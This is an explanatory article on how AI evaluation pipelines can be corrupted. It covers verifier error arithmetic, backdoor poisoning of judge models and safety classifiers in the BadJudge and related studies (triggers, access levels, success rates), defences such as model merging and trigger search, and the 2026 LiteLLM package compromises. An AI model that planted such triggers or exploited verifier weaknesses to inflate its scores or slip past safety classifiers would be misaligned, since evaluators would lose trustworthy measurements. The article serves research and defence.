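# Verifier poisoning and model provenance in AI evaluation pipelines

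## What an evaluation pipeline trusts

An AI evaluation is a test that scores how capable an AI system is or how safely it behaves. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of tasks, a procedure for running a system on them, and a rule for scoring the results. Companies use these scores to choose models, leaderboards rank models by them, and developers cite them when claiming that a new model improves on the last one.

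Marking outputs by hand is slow and expensive, so software does much of the marking. A verifier is any automated component that decides whether an output is correct, good or safe. Some verifiers are short programs, and many are language models. Anyone who can alter the verifier can alter the score without touching the system being tested. One way to do this is poisoning, which means deliberately altering a model's training data or internals so that it misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Model provenance means keeping track of where a model came from, what went into it, and whether the copy in use is still that model.

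### One test item, from question to score

Take a single maths problem whose answer is one third. On its way to a published score it passes through six stages:

task data → harness → evaluated system → verifier → aggregation → published score

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) write an evaluation pipeline as nested functions, score = A(E(I(m, P(D)))), where D is the dataset, P the prompt, I the procedure that runs model m, E the extraction and scoring of its replies, and A the aggregation. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models, a single choice other than the model could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

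The task data contain the question and a reference answer. Anyone who relies on the score trusts that the reference is right and that the system has not seen it before. A dataset's supplier can get the reference wrong by accident. Berriche and colleagues picked out 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the reference, ran an automated check on 998 of them, and confirmed 238 as errors. Because they selected suspicious questions, this error rate does not apply to the benchmarks as a whole. An outsider who can edit a public source can plant an error. The developer being graded can also compromise the data by training on it. Keeping the questions private only partly prevents this. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that an evaluator who tests a proprietary model through its owner's API sends the owner those questions in plain text.

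The harness is the software that sends the question to the evaluated system, collects the reply and calls the verifier. It also sets the wording around the question and the maximum length of the reply. Its users trust that it gave the system a fair chance to answer, and when it didn't, the cause is usually accidental. One benchmark in the audit capped replies at five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a cap of at least 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the scoring code found stray answer letters in the error messages. With the cap at 16, it scored 81.4%.

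At the third stage, the reader trusts that the system behind the interface is the one named in the results, although its developer or the hosting company could change that system. Agents, which are systems that run commands and edit files to finish a task, add a further difficulty because they may work on the same machine as the tests that grade them. If an agent alters what the scoring function reads, even a correct function can give a misleading result. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the evaluated agent, and any untrusted code it invokes, as the adversary. It still trusts the host machine, its operating system, the container runtime (the software that walls a program off from the rest of the machine) and its own monitoring components.

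Suppose the evaluated system answers 12/36. The verifier compares that with the reference answer, 1/3, and returns a verdict. The reader trusts that the verdict is right and that it follows the same rule as last month's verdicts. The verifier's supplier, a company that hosts the verifier as a service, or an attacker who gains access to its files can change that rule. The evaluated system can also influence the verdict through the text it submits.

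Aggregation combines verdicts into one score, and the reader trusts the method used to calculate it. On one task in the audit, the model Gemma-4 gave 1,000 replies. The scoring code could parse only two, and both were correct. The benchmark excluded unparseable replies from the denominator, so it reported a score of 100%. Counting all 1,000 replies gives 0.2%. This could happen without anyone intending it, but a developer reporting its own results has an obvious reason to prefer the rule that gives the higher score.

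Finally, an evaluation pipeline depends on how developers decide what to publish. According to *TRUST* (2026), a developer can mislead with accurate numbers by submitting only the versions that did well in private, or by filtering the comparisons afterwards. Outsiders can also organise votes on leaderboards that rank models by public preference. A score alone doesn't show how the system earned it. According to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a run that fabricates a plausible value gets exactly the same score as one that computed it.

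The largest distortions in the cybersecurity audit came from accidental misconfiguration. Using only the benchmarks' documentation, Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they examined. When misconfiguration is this common and this poorly recorded, deliberate tampering that shifts a score by a few points would not stand out.

### Three kinds of verifier

An answer checker compares an output with a known answer by fixed rules. The open-source library math-verify does this for mathematics, and code benchmarks use a similar checker that runs the submitted program against tests. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Across 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two configurations of math-verify gave different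 verdicts on 49.9% of pairs. Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, accounted for 93.0% of the failures in the library's default configuration. These figures do not translate directly into lost benchmark points, because models do not produce every variant equally often.

A safety classifier labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless; Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a common one. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical outputs to eight automated evaluators. On Llama-3's responses to one attack, the HarmBench classifier counted 1.9% as successful attacks and OpenAI's moderation service counted 7.7%. The human labels, which came from a single annotator, put the rate at 5.0%. On Llama-2's responses, the same two classifiers counted 4.4% and 3.5% respectively, so they gave opposite rankings of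 which model was more vulnerable. Some of these differences are errors, and some reflect different definitions of harm. Measuring a verifier's error rate requires first deciding which verdicts are correct, and for harm that is partly a choice.

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It correctly identified an estimated 87.1% of the true matches (its sensitivity) and 96.8% of the non-matches (its specificity).

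*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies and found that rule-based answer checkers mostly fail by rejecting good answers, while judge models mostly fail by accepting bad ones. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, and what a verifier checks and who built it predict the direction of its errors better than its type does.

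### How verifier error becomes score error

Two error rates are enough to connect the verifier to the score. Let p be the true pass rate, FN the share of right answers that the verifier rejects, and FP the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Right answers make up p of the total and pass with probability 1 − FN; wrong answers make up 1 − p and pass with probability FP. So

observed pass rate = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

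For a safety test, read "right" as "harmless": a harmful output that the classifier lets through then counts towards FP.

Suppose p = 0.40, FN = 0.10 and FP = 0.05. The observed rate is 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39, close enough to the true rate not to cause concern. If FP then rises unnoticed to 0.15, the observed rate becomes 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, and the system appears to have gained six points even though it has not changed.

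A bad verifier can still produce a score with little bias, because false positives raise the score, false negatives lower it, and the two can cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that they cancel when the true pass rate is FP/(FP + FN). Below that rate the raw score is too high, and above it too low. In the example, the rise in FP moves this point from one third to 0.60, so a score that was slightly too low becomes clearly too high. Verifier errors also shrink differences between systems, multiplying the true gap by 1 − FN − FP. With the original rates, a true gap of ten points is measured as 8.5.

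When both error rates are known, and FN + FP is below 1, one can run the formula backwards:

p = (observed − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Applied to the first score, it gives the correct value, (0.39 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.40. The study of AI reviewers used it on real results. With that judge's error rates, the crossing point is about 20%. As expected, the correction moved raw match rates near 20% by less than a point, and it moved raw rates of 5 to 8% the most.

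The correction is reliable only if the error rates used in it are accurate. Correcting the second score, 0.45, with the current FP of 0.15 gives 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. Using the old FP of 0.05 instead gives 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. The calibration set may have a different share of right answers from the test set, but the probability of each verdict given the true label must be the same in both. With FN = 0.10, FP = 0.30 and a raw score of 0.30, they need about 200 calibration examples to bring the confidence interval below ten points, even with an unlimited test set.

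A verifier's error rates can go out of date, or be wrong from the start, even if the verifier doesn't change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured one judge's 1 − FN − FP on the same biology questions as 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one set of error rates for both models in that subject could make the better model appear worse, with apparent confidence. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models and 17% from strong ones. FP rose from 0.32 to 0.83 because the strong models' wrong answers looked more convincing.

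Sometimes a judge's count cannot be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that screened a commercial system's conversations for faults and caught roughly a fifth of the known patterns. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, so reweighting its flags could not recover the true number of faults.

### Four failures that look alike

A score that is too high may have any of four histories.

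Constant error is the error a verifier makes when nobody has tampered with it. For example, one checker in Xin's audit allows a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts whole-number answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. Because this flaw is stable, calibration can measure its average effect, and scores from different months stay comparable as long as the mix of questions and answers stays similar.

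Deliberate corruption means that someone has altered the verifier to serve a purpose. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. It is hard to detect because it may leave FP on ordinary items unchanged, in which case a calibration set made of ordinary items will show nothing wrong.

In exploitation, the verifier is unchanged and the outputs move towards its weak spots, whether or not anyone intends it. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) re-ranked search systems' results with a judge model and then scored them with the same judge. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the judge, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. The correction formula is weak here because it assumes that error rates do not depend on the content of the answer, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain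 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. If certain phrasings raise FP, the formula corrects for the average and the result is still biased. A constant error can also become an exploited one. The off-by-one tolerance, for example, does little harm until a system in training comes to rely on it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage in training depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the system can find the error and reproduce it.

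Silent change is a change to a model, its prompt or the way a company serves it that users do not hear about, such as a routine version update. FP and FN jump when the change is made, for every evaluated system at once though not necessarily by the same amount, so scores from before and after no longer measure the same thing. The six-point gain in the worked example could come from silent change, corruption or exploitation, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

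### Terms for files and for tests

A hash is a short value that a standard function computes from a file. Changing even a single bit of the file changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file. A match doesn't show whether the file is any good, since a poisoned model also has a valid hash.

A signer uses a private key to compute a file's digital signature, usually from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that someone with the private key signed exactly that file. The signature does not show that the signer knew what was in the file, or that nobody had stolen the key.

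Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. When the verifier is a judge model, the weights are its largest part, but the prompt, settings and serving software also affect the verdict, so two evaluators with identical weights can get different scores.

The supply chain is everything in the pipeline that its operator got from someone else, including datasets, base models, software packages and hosted services. It has layers that most users don't examine. Xin had to pin the version of a parsing library that the answer checkers depend on, because the checkers behave differently from one version to another. Reproducible builds address part of this chain by letting anyone recreate a piece of software bit for bit from its declared inputs.

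Canary suites and canary strings have similar names but unrelated purposes. A canary suite is a fixed set of items with known correct verdicts. An evaluator rescores these items regularly to see whether the verifier has changed, which in effect measures FP and FN again. A canary string is a unique marker that a benchmark's authors put in their test files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, or so that others can detect that a model has trained on them.

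## Poisoned judge models and safety classifiers

Developers usually make a judge model or a safety classifier by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing language model on examples of a specific task. Each example pairs a text with the verdict that the verifier should give. An attacker can plant a backdoor by inserting an unusual feature, the trigger, into some of the examples and ensuring that those examples all have the same verdict. The model learns how to grade from the clean examples, but the poisoned ones teach it to give the attacker's chosen verdict whenever the trigger appears. These two behaviors rarely conflict during training, so the model can learn both.

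Routine validation is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If the trigger turns up in one ordinary answer in 100,000, a calibration set of 200 answers has a 0.2% chance of containing it. The effect on a score can still be large. If the system that scored 39% in the earlier example puts the trigger in a tenth of its answers, and the trigger forces a pass, its score rises to 0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1, or about 45%. An unnoticed rise in FP produced the same six-point gain.

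In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two open models to sort synthetic security alerts into malicious and benign, and mixed in malicious alerts from one user that they had labelled benign. Both poisoned models scored 82.7% on validation, against about 18% for the same models without fine-tuning. A security team would have seen a large improvement, even though both models missed every malicious alert from that user. However, 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, so a model that called everything benign would have scored about as well. The paper does not report how the poisoned models treated malicious alerts from other users, so they may have stopped flagging anything.

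### BadJudge: three levels of access

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, ran a much fuller set of experiments on judge models. Their main judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with seven billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to score answers from 1 to 5. They poisoned 10% of its training examples with a trigger, which was a rare word, a writing style or a type of sentence structure. The judge then scored a version of Llama-3-8B that they had trained to put the trigger in every answer, using the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a standard set of conversation questions.

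They compared attackers with three levels of access to the judge:

- **Web content.** The attacker publishes text and hopes that the judge's developer collects it. They control what the text contains, but not its score or whether it enters the training set. Tong and colleagues simulated this by adding the trigger only to examples that already had the top score, so every label stayed correct.
- **A malicious annotator.** The attacker also controls the score, but not which examples the developer uses. Here they added the trigger to randomly chosen examples and changed the scores to 5.
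- **Altered weights.** The attacker supplies the finished model and so controls everything. Here they poisoned only examples with lower scores and changed those to 5, so that nothing except the trigger could explain the high score.

The attack success rate is the share of answers that received the top score. Clean accuracy is how often the judge's score for an answer without the trigger exactly matched GPT-4o-mini's score. Clean accuracy was 42.5% before poisoning.

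| Access | Trigger | Mean score, before → after | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web content | Rare word | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1.3% | 55.0% |
| Web content | Style | 1.55 → 1.24 | 0% → 0% | 47.5% |
| Web content | Structure | 1.39 → 1.34 | 0% → 0% | 51.2% |
| Annotator | Rare word | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Annotator | Style | 2.38 → 4.62 | 13.8% → 85.0% | 23.8% |
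| Annotator | Structure | 1.38 → 1.70 | 0% → 10.0% | 43.8% |
| Altered weights | Rare word | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Altered weights | Style | 1.77 → 4.00 | 5.0% → 62.5% | 33.8% |
| Altered weights | Structure | 1.77 → 4.71 | 5.0% → 87.5% | 25.0% |

An attacker who controls a judge's weights can almost completely determine its scores. With the rare word as the trigger, the judge's mean score rose from 1.51 to 4.90, while GPT-4o-mini gave the system's answers an average of 1.61. The same attack worked on judges built from Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with success rates of 90.0% and 78.8%.

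The evidence for the weakest attacker is much thinner. The abstract reports a 20% score inflation from web content alone, which seems to refer to the rise of one point out of five with the rare-word trigger. The score fell slightly with the other two triggers. Even with the rare word, the judge gave the top mark to only one answer in 80.

Poisoning also sometimes reduced clean accuracy, measured as agreement with GPT-4o-mini. With altered weights, the rare-word trigger left it intact, but the structure trigger cut it from 42.5% to 25.0%. Random scoring would give 20%. With 80 prompts, the standard error is about five percentage points, so small changes mean little, but this drop is large enough for ordinary validation to catch. The subtler triggers, which a human reader is less likely to notice, tended to do more damage to the judge's normal grading.

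The paper's best-known claim is that poisoning 1% of the training data triples the attacker's score. This again assumes full control of the training data. In the main text, the score rises from 1.4 to 4.6, and the judge gives the top mark 81.2% of the time. In the appendix's detailed results, the score rises from 2.03 to 4.54, a little more than double, with a success rate of 76.3%. The stealth results also differ. Clean accuracy falls by about five points in the main text but halves in the appendix, from 45.0% to 22.5%.

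Some judges choose the better of two answers instead of giving a score. Such a judge, with altered weights, preferred the attacker's system to a fixed rival in 95.0% of comparisons when the rare word was present, up from 22.5%. But its clean accuracy fell from 78.8% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the style and structure triggers, the attacker's system won fewer comparisons than before.

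Tong and colleagues also poisoned a safety classifier, a small version of Llama Guard. The paper gives three different figures for how often the poisoned classifier passed harmful prompts as harmless: 89% in the abstract, 82.9% in the introduction, and 83.9% in a later passage. The results table supports 82.9%. It also shows that the rate was already 45.0% before poisoning, so the attack added about 38 percentage points. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%, which makes this the paper's clearest case of a backdoor that normal validation would miss.

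### What the attacker needs

BadJudge assumes that the attacker controls both the judge and the candidate, the system being evaluated. A developer who wants a better score already controls the candidate and can train it to produce the trigger. Poisoning the judge is harder, unless both models descend from the same tampered base model.

Tong and colleagues also tried the reverse attack, in which a competitor unknowingly builds on tampered weights and its model produces a trigger that earns the lowest score. With altered weights, the poisoned judge gave the competitor the lowest score in 96% to 100% of cases. The competitor's answers were poor, so the judge had already given them the lowest score in 69% to 81% of cases before poisoning. This left less room for the attack to show an effect.

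All of these judges were small open models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. Tong and colleagues argue that public leaderboards with much larger judges are also at risk, but they did not poison a judge of that size. One might expect large models to be safer because they train on much more clean data, so a few poisoned documents should have little effect.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that expectation in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Success depended on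 the number of poisoned documents, and the amount of clean text made little difference.

In that experiment, the model learned a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish when the trigger appeared. Giving good marks to bad work is a different behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test a verifier. They did find the same pattern with two other behaviours: switching from English to German, and complying with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. For the second, which is closer to a verifier's job, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate.

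These results make percentages a poor guide to the effort an attack needs. The 1% in BadJudge is roughly 1,000 of about 100,000 examples. If the number of poisoned examples needed also stays constant for judges, an attacker would not need ten times as many to poison a training set ten times larger. The main uncertainty is whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives later training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how they had planted it. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive the full post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant or a judge.

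Some operators regularly retrain a safety classifier on the attacks that users send, which makes it easier for attackers to poison. In *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), poisoning 1% of such a classifier's training data made it flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless input, or miss up to 96% of harmful inputs that carried a trigger.

### Damage without an attacker

Fine-tuning can also ruin a verifier by accident. Companies adapt safety classifiers to their own field by training them on, for example, medical or legal text. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) simulated this by fine-tuning three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify its replies as refusal, compliance or neither.

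IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3's rose from 5% to 15%, although the paper describes all three models as degraded. The test used only 20 prompts, so WildGuard's change amounts to six prompts and Llama Guard 3's to two.

The keyword method is a bigger problem. A guard model outputs a label and does not need to refuse in words. Before any fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard's replies counted as neither refusal nor compliance, which suggests the method missed its verdicts. A second test of WildGuard is more convincing. Across four sets of harmful prompts, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. Llama Guard 3 was the judge in that test, so its errors affect both figures.

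Granite Guardian's collapse is too large for a small sample to explain. After fine-tuning, all of its replies fell into the "neither" category, and its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts had become indistinguishable. It seems to have stopped working as a classifier. The effect on a safety score would then depend on how the harness handles unreadable verdicts. If it counts them as "not flagged", the evaluated system would appear perfectly safe.

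The choice of training data may have made the damage worse. Alpaca teaches a model to follow general instructions, while a company adapting a guard model would more likely train it on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text from its own field. Hossain and colleagues did not test that case, but they did show that some of the damage can be avoided. When they added a penalty during fine-tuning for disturbing the internal features that separate harmful from harmless prompts, Granite Guardian still refused 75% of the harmful prompts.

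Accidental damage is much easier to detect than a backdoor because it affects ordinary inputs. Rescoring even a few known harmful prompts, as a canary suite does, would have shown that Granite Guardian no longer flagged any of them. The same prompts would not expose a backdoor unless one of them contained the trigger.

### Filtering data and searching for triggers

The most direct defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. This requires access to the training data, which people who download a finished judge don't have. Even with access, the examples can be hard to recognise. In BadJudge's web-content setting, every label is correct, so checking the labels would find nothing. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, a filter would have to find 250 documents in 260 billion tokens of text. They also cite work in which a model learned responses to specific prompts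 even though those prompts never appeared in its training data, so a filter looking for them would miss the poisoned examples.

A defender can instead screen each text as it reaches the judge. Tong and colleagues tested three such detectors against the altered-weights attack. The first looks for words that make a sentence less natural. It caught 93.8% of the texts with the rare word but also flagged 82.5% of clean texts, so its warnings carry little information. The second looks for words that cause abrupt changes inside the model. It flagged only 20% of clean texts, but it missed every text with the rare-word or style trigger and caught about half of those with the structure trigger. The third uses a larger model to check whether the judge's written reasons match its score. It flagged clean texts more often than poisoned ones.

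Paraphrasing every answer to destroy a possible trigger is also risky, because a judge is often supposed to grade style, which paraphrasing changes. An attacker can also hide the trigger outside the answer, in the instruction or the grading rubric. The judge gave the top score 60.0% of the time when Tong and colleagues put the trigger in the instruction, and 67.5% of the time when they put it in the rubric.

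In a trigger search, the defender picks a suspicious output, such as the label "harmless", and looks for an input feature that makes the model produce it regardless of the rest of the text. If a short feature does so reliably, it may be a backdoor trigger. The search is most practical for models with few possible outputs, such as a two-label classifier. Tong and colleagues consider it unworkable for their judges, which write feedback as well as a score and so have a vast number of possible outputs. A defender could perhaps search on the score alone, but Tong and colleagues did not test this.

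To find a trigger, the search must also be able to represent it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a series of novels, not to the series as a topic. A search through individual words could try every character's name without setting off the backdoor.

### Merging models

Tong and colleagues had the most success with model merging. This takes two models that developers fine-tuned from the same base, A and B, and averages their weights number by number:

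merged weights = αA + (1 − α)B

With α = 0.5, each model contributes half. The hope is that averaging preserves the ability to grade, because both models share it, and weakens a backdoor that sits in different weights in each model. Developers of judge models already merge a scoring judge with a comparing judge to get one model that does both, so the defence requires little extra effort from them.

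Merging cut the success rate of the altered-weights attack on the scoring judge from 93.8% to zero, even though both merged models were poisoned. The mean score fell from 4.90 to 1.62, and clean accuracy rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate to 6.3%, but clean accuracy fell to 35.0%. Adding a few correctly graded examples to the judge's prompt left the success rate at 75.0%.

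The abstract's claim that merging reduces attack success to near zero holds only for the scoring judge. For the judge in the appendix that compares two answers, merging reduced the success rate from 95.0% to 58.8%. The unpoisoned judge had preferred the attacker's system in 22.5% of comparisons, so half of the increase from poisoning remained. In the web-content setting, merging raised the success rate from 31.2% to 46.2%.

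Later work gives further reasons for caution about weight averaging. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora et al., 2025) reports that averaging typically needs three to six models from the same base and is less effective when some of them share a backdoor. It proposes combining whole components from different models instead, on the theory that two backdoors seldom occupy the same components. Its experiments suggest that this works with fewer models. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested averaging against a backdoor designed with merging in mind. The attack success rate was 91.7% after averaging two models and 87.5% after averaging three, but fell to zero with six or seven. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) tests ways of removing backdoors that survive merging.

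The later experiments don't contradict the zero in BadJudge, because they used different tasks and, in Chen and colleagues' case, an attacker who was prepared for the defence. But they suggest that the zero was a favourable case. To use merging, an evaluator would need several judges from the same base model, preferably from suppliers unlikely to share a source of poisoned data. The merged judge is a new verifier with its own FN and FP, so the evaluator would have to repeat the calibration.

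### Backdoors that testing cannot find

These defences fail for practical reasons, but detection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test can catch every backdoor. The proof considers a user with realistic limits on computing power who receives a finished classifier from an outside company that trained it and may be malicious.

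Their first construction works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures. The company adds a hidden check to the model. For almost every input, the check fails and the model behaves exactly as before. If part of the input encodes a valid signature of the rest, the model changes its verdict. Only the holder of the private key can produce such an input, and they can do so by slightly altering any input. A tester who found an input on which the original and backdoored models disagreed would have forged a signature. So if the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only submit inputs and read verdicts has no practical way to find such an input, even with the original model to compare against.

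This proof does not cover a tester who can inspect the model's internals, where the signature check might be visible. In a second construction, a tester who can see all the weights and training data still cannot tell a clean model from a backdoored one. The company trains honestly on the data it was given and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so an audit of the data would find nothing. This second proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it applies only to simple kinds of model, such as networks with one layer of random features, and not to the transformers behind today's judge models.

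The attacks in BadJudge are unlike both constructions because the attacker plants the backdoor through training examples and has no guarantee that it will stay hidden. A defender may well find such a backdoor, but if a search finds nothing, the evaluator still has to trust whoever trained the verifier and everyone who could have changed its files since.

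## Compromised packages and model files

An attacker can change a verdict without poisoning the verifier during training, because the harness runs a lot of code that its operator didn't write. Most of that code can access the verifier's files, inputs or output.

### What a harness installs and loads

A typical harness starts from a container image, a packaged copy of an operating system with software already installed. The operator adds packages, mostly from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that Python's installer uses by default. The harness then downloads datasets. Some older benchmarks come with a script that fetches and arranges the data when the dataset is loaded. Hugging Face, the main public host for models and datasets, dropped support for these scripts from its dataset library in 2025, but a harness with an older version can still run them. If the judge or the evaluated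 system runs locally, the harness also loads model files.

Evaluators who reach models through APIs often install a gateway, which gives every provider's models the same interface. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has 97 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. A gateway stores the organisation's keys for each provider and relays prompts and responses. In an evaluation, the test questions, the answers and the judge's verdicts may all go through it.

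Most packages depend on other packages, which the installer fetches automatically, so an evaluator who chooses ten packages may end up with a hundred. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports a warning from the security company Check Point that LiteLLM may be running where nobody deliberately installed it, because many AI platforms include it.

A malicious package can do harm even if the harness never uses it. Python runs certain startup files from its package folder every time it starts, whichever package put them there. A simple answer checker that never calls a model is therefore exposed if it shares a Python installation with a malicious gateway package. Attackers used these startup files in both LiteLLM compromises of 2026.

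### March: a stolen publishing credential

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM (1.82.7) to PyPI, and soon afterwards uploaded another (1.82.8). According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker bypassed the project's release process by uploading the files directly, probably through a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

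The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the infected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, so the code ran whenever Python started. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the code tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster and left behind a program that could fetch and run more code.

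A mistake by the attacker exposed the malicious code. The startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the startup file again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how one user traced the crash to the package he had just installed. FutureSearch, the AI company that first reported the problem to PyPI, published his findings on its site. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the project owner's account closed the public bug report while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

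The attack affected people who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or who installed other software that did so. It did not affect those who had pinned their dependencies, which means telling the installer exactly which version to fetch. The official LiteLLM container was safe because its dependencies were pinned. Still, 40 minutes was long enough to do widespread damage. In August, the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

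LiteLLM believes the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build process. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP had published a poisoned version of Trivy five days earlier. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made component for automated builds, to malicious code.

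The same group seems to have carried out both attacks, and the timing is consistent with the Trivy attack leading to the LiteLLM one, but it is still unclear how the attacker got from Trivy to LiteLLM's credentials. BoostSecurity checked LiteLLM's build logs for 19 to 24 March, and every run it sampled had installed the previous, clean version of Trivy. It also found no sign that LiteLLM used the Trivy GitHub action.

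### October: a malicious release from the real pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes: security scans ran in isolated environments, releases came from a separate repository, and the project signed its container images and stopped using long-lived publishing credentials. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release.

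In October an attacker got past all of this. In LiteLLM's own words, "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) follows the project's root-cause analysis:

1. On 27 May, someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service for running agents. The team noticed and flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
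2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter that service. It held a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, which it used for the routine job of proposing code changes. The token gave the attacker control of every repository.
3. With that control, the attacker ran build jobs that leaked similar tokens from two engineers.
4. Earlier in the week of the attack, the team had relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. On 21 October, the attacker used one stolen token to trigger the release and another to approve it.

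The attacker had also changed where the release process got its source code. The genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm, but Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records list Berri-AI/litellm. The pipeline ran normally on the wrong code and produced an image with a valid signature, which showed only that LiteLLM's pipeline had signed it. LiteLLM later replaced its signing key, and its *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust the old key only on images published before 1.107.0.

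The package stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The security company Wiz, which The Vanguard USA cites, put downloads at about 49,000, although automated systems often download the same package many times. Container images, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable", were exposed for about two and a half hours, so choosing a stable release gave no protection.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes code that stole credentials through Python's startup files and could load more code from a remote server. It also searched for the login files of AI coding tools and, on machines running LiteLLM as a shared gateway, for the provider keys in its database. According to the root-cause analysis quoted in Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, the attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens",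 which let their holder run models at someone else's expense. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which models they gave access to.

An evaluator who compares many models may keep API keys for all the major providers in one place, which makes the evaluator a worthwhile target even for an attacker with no interest in the scores.

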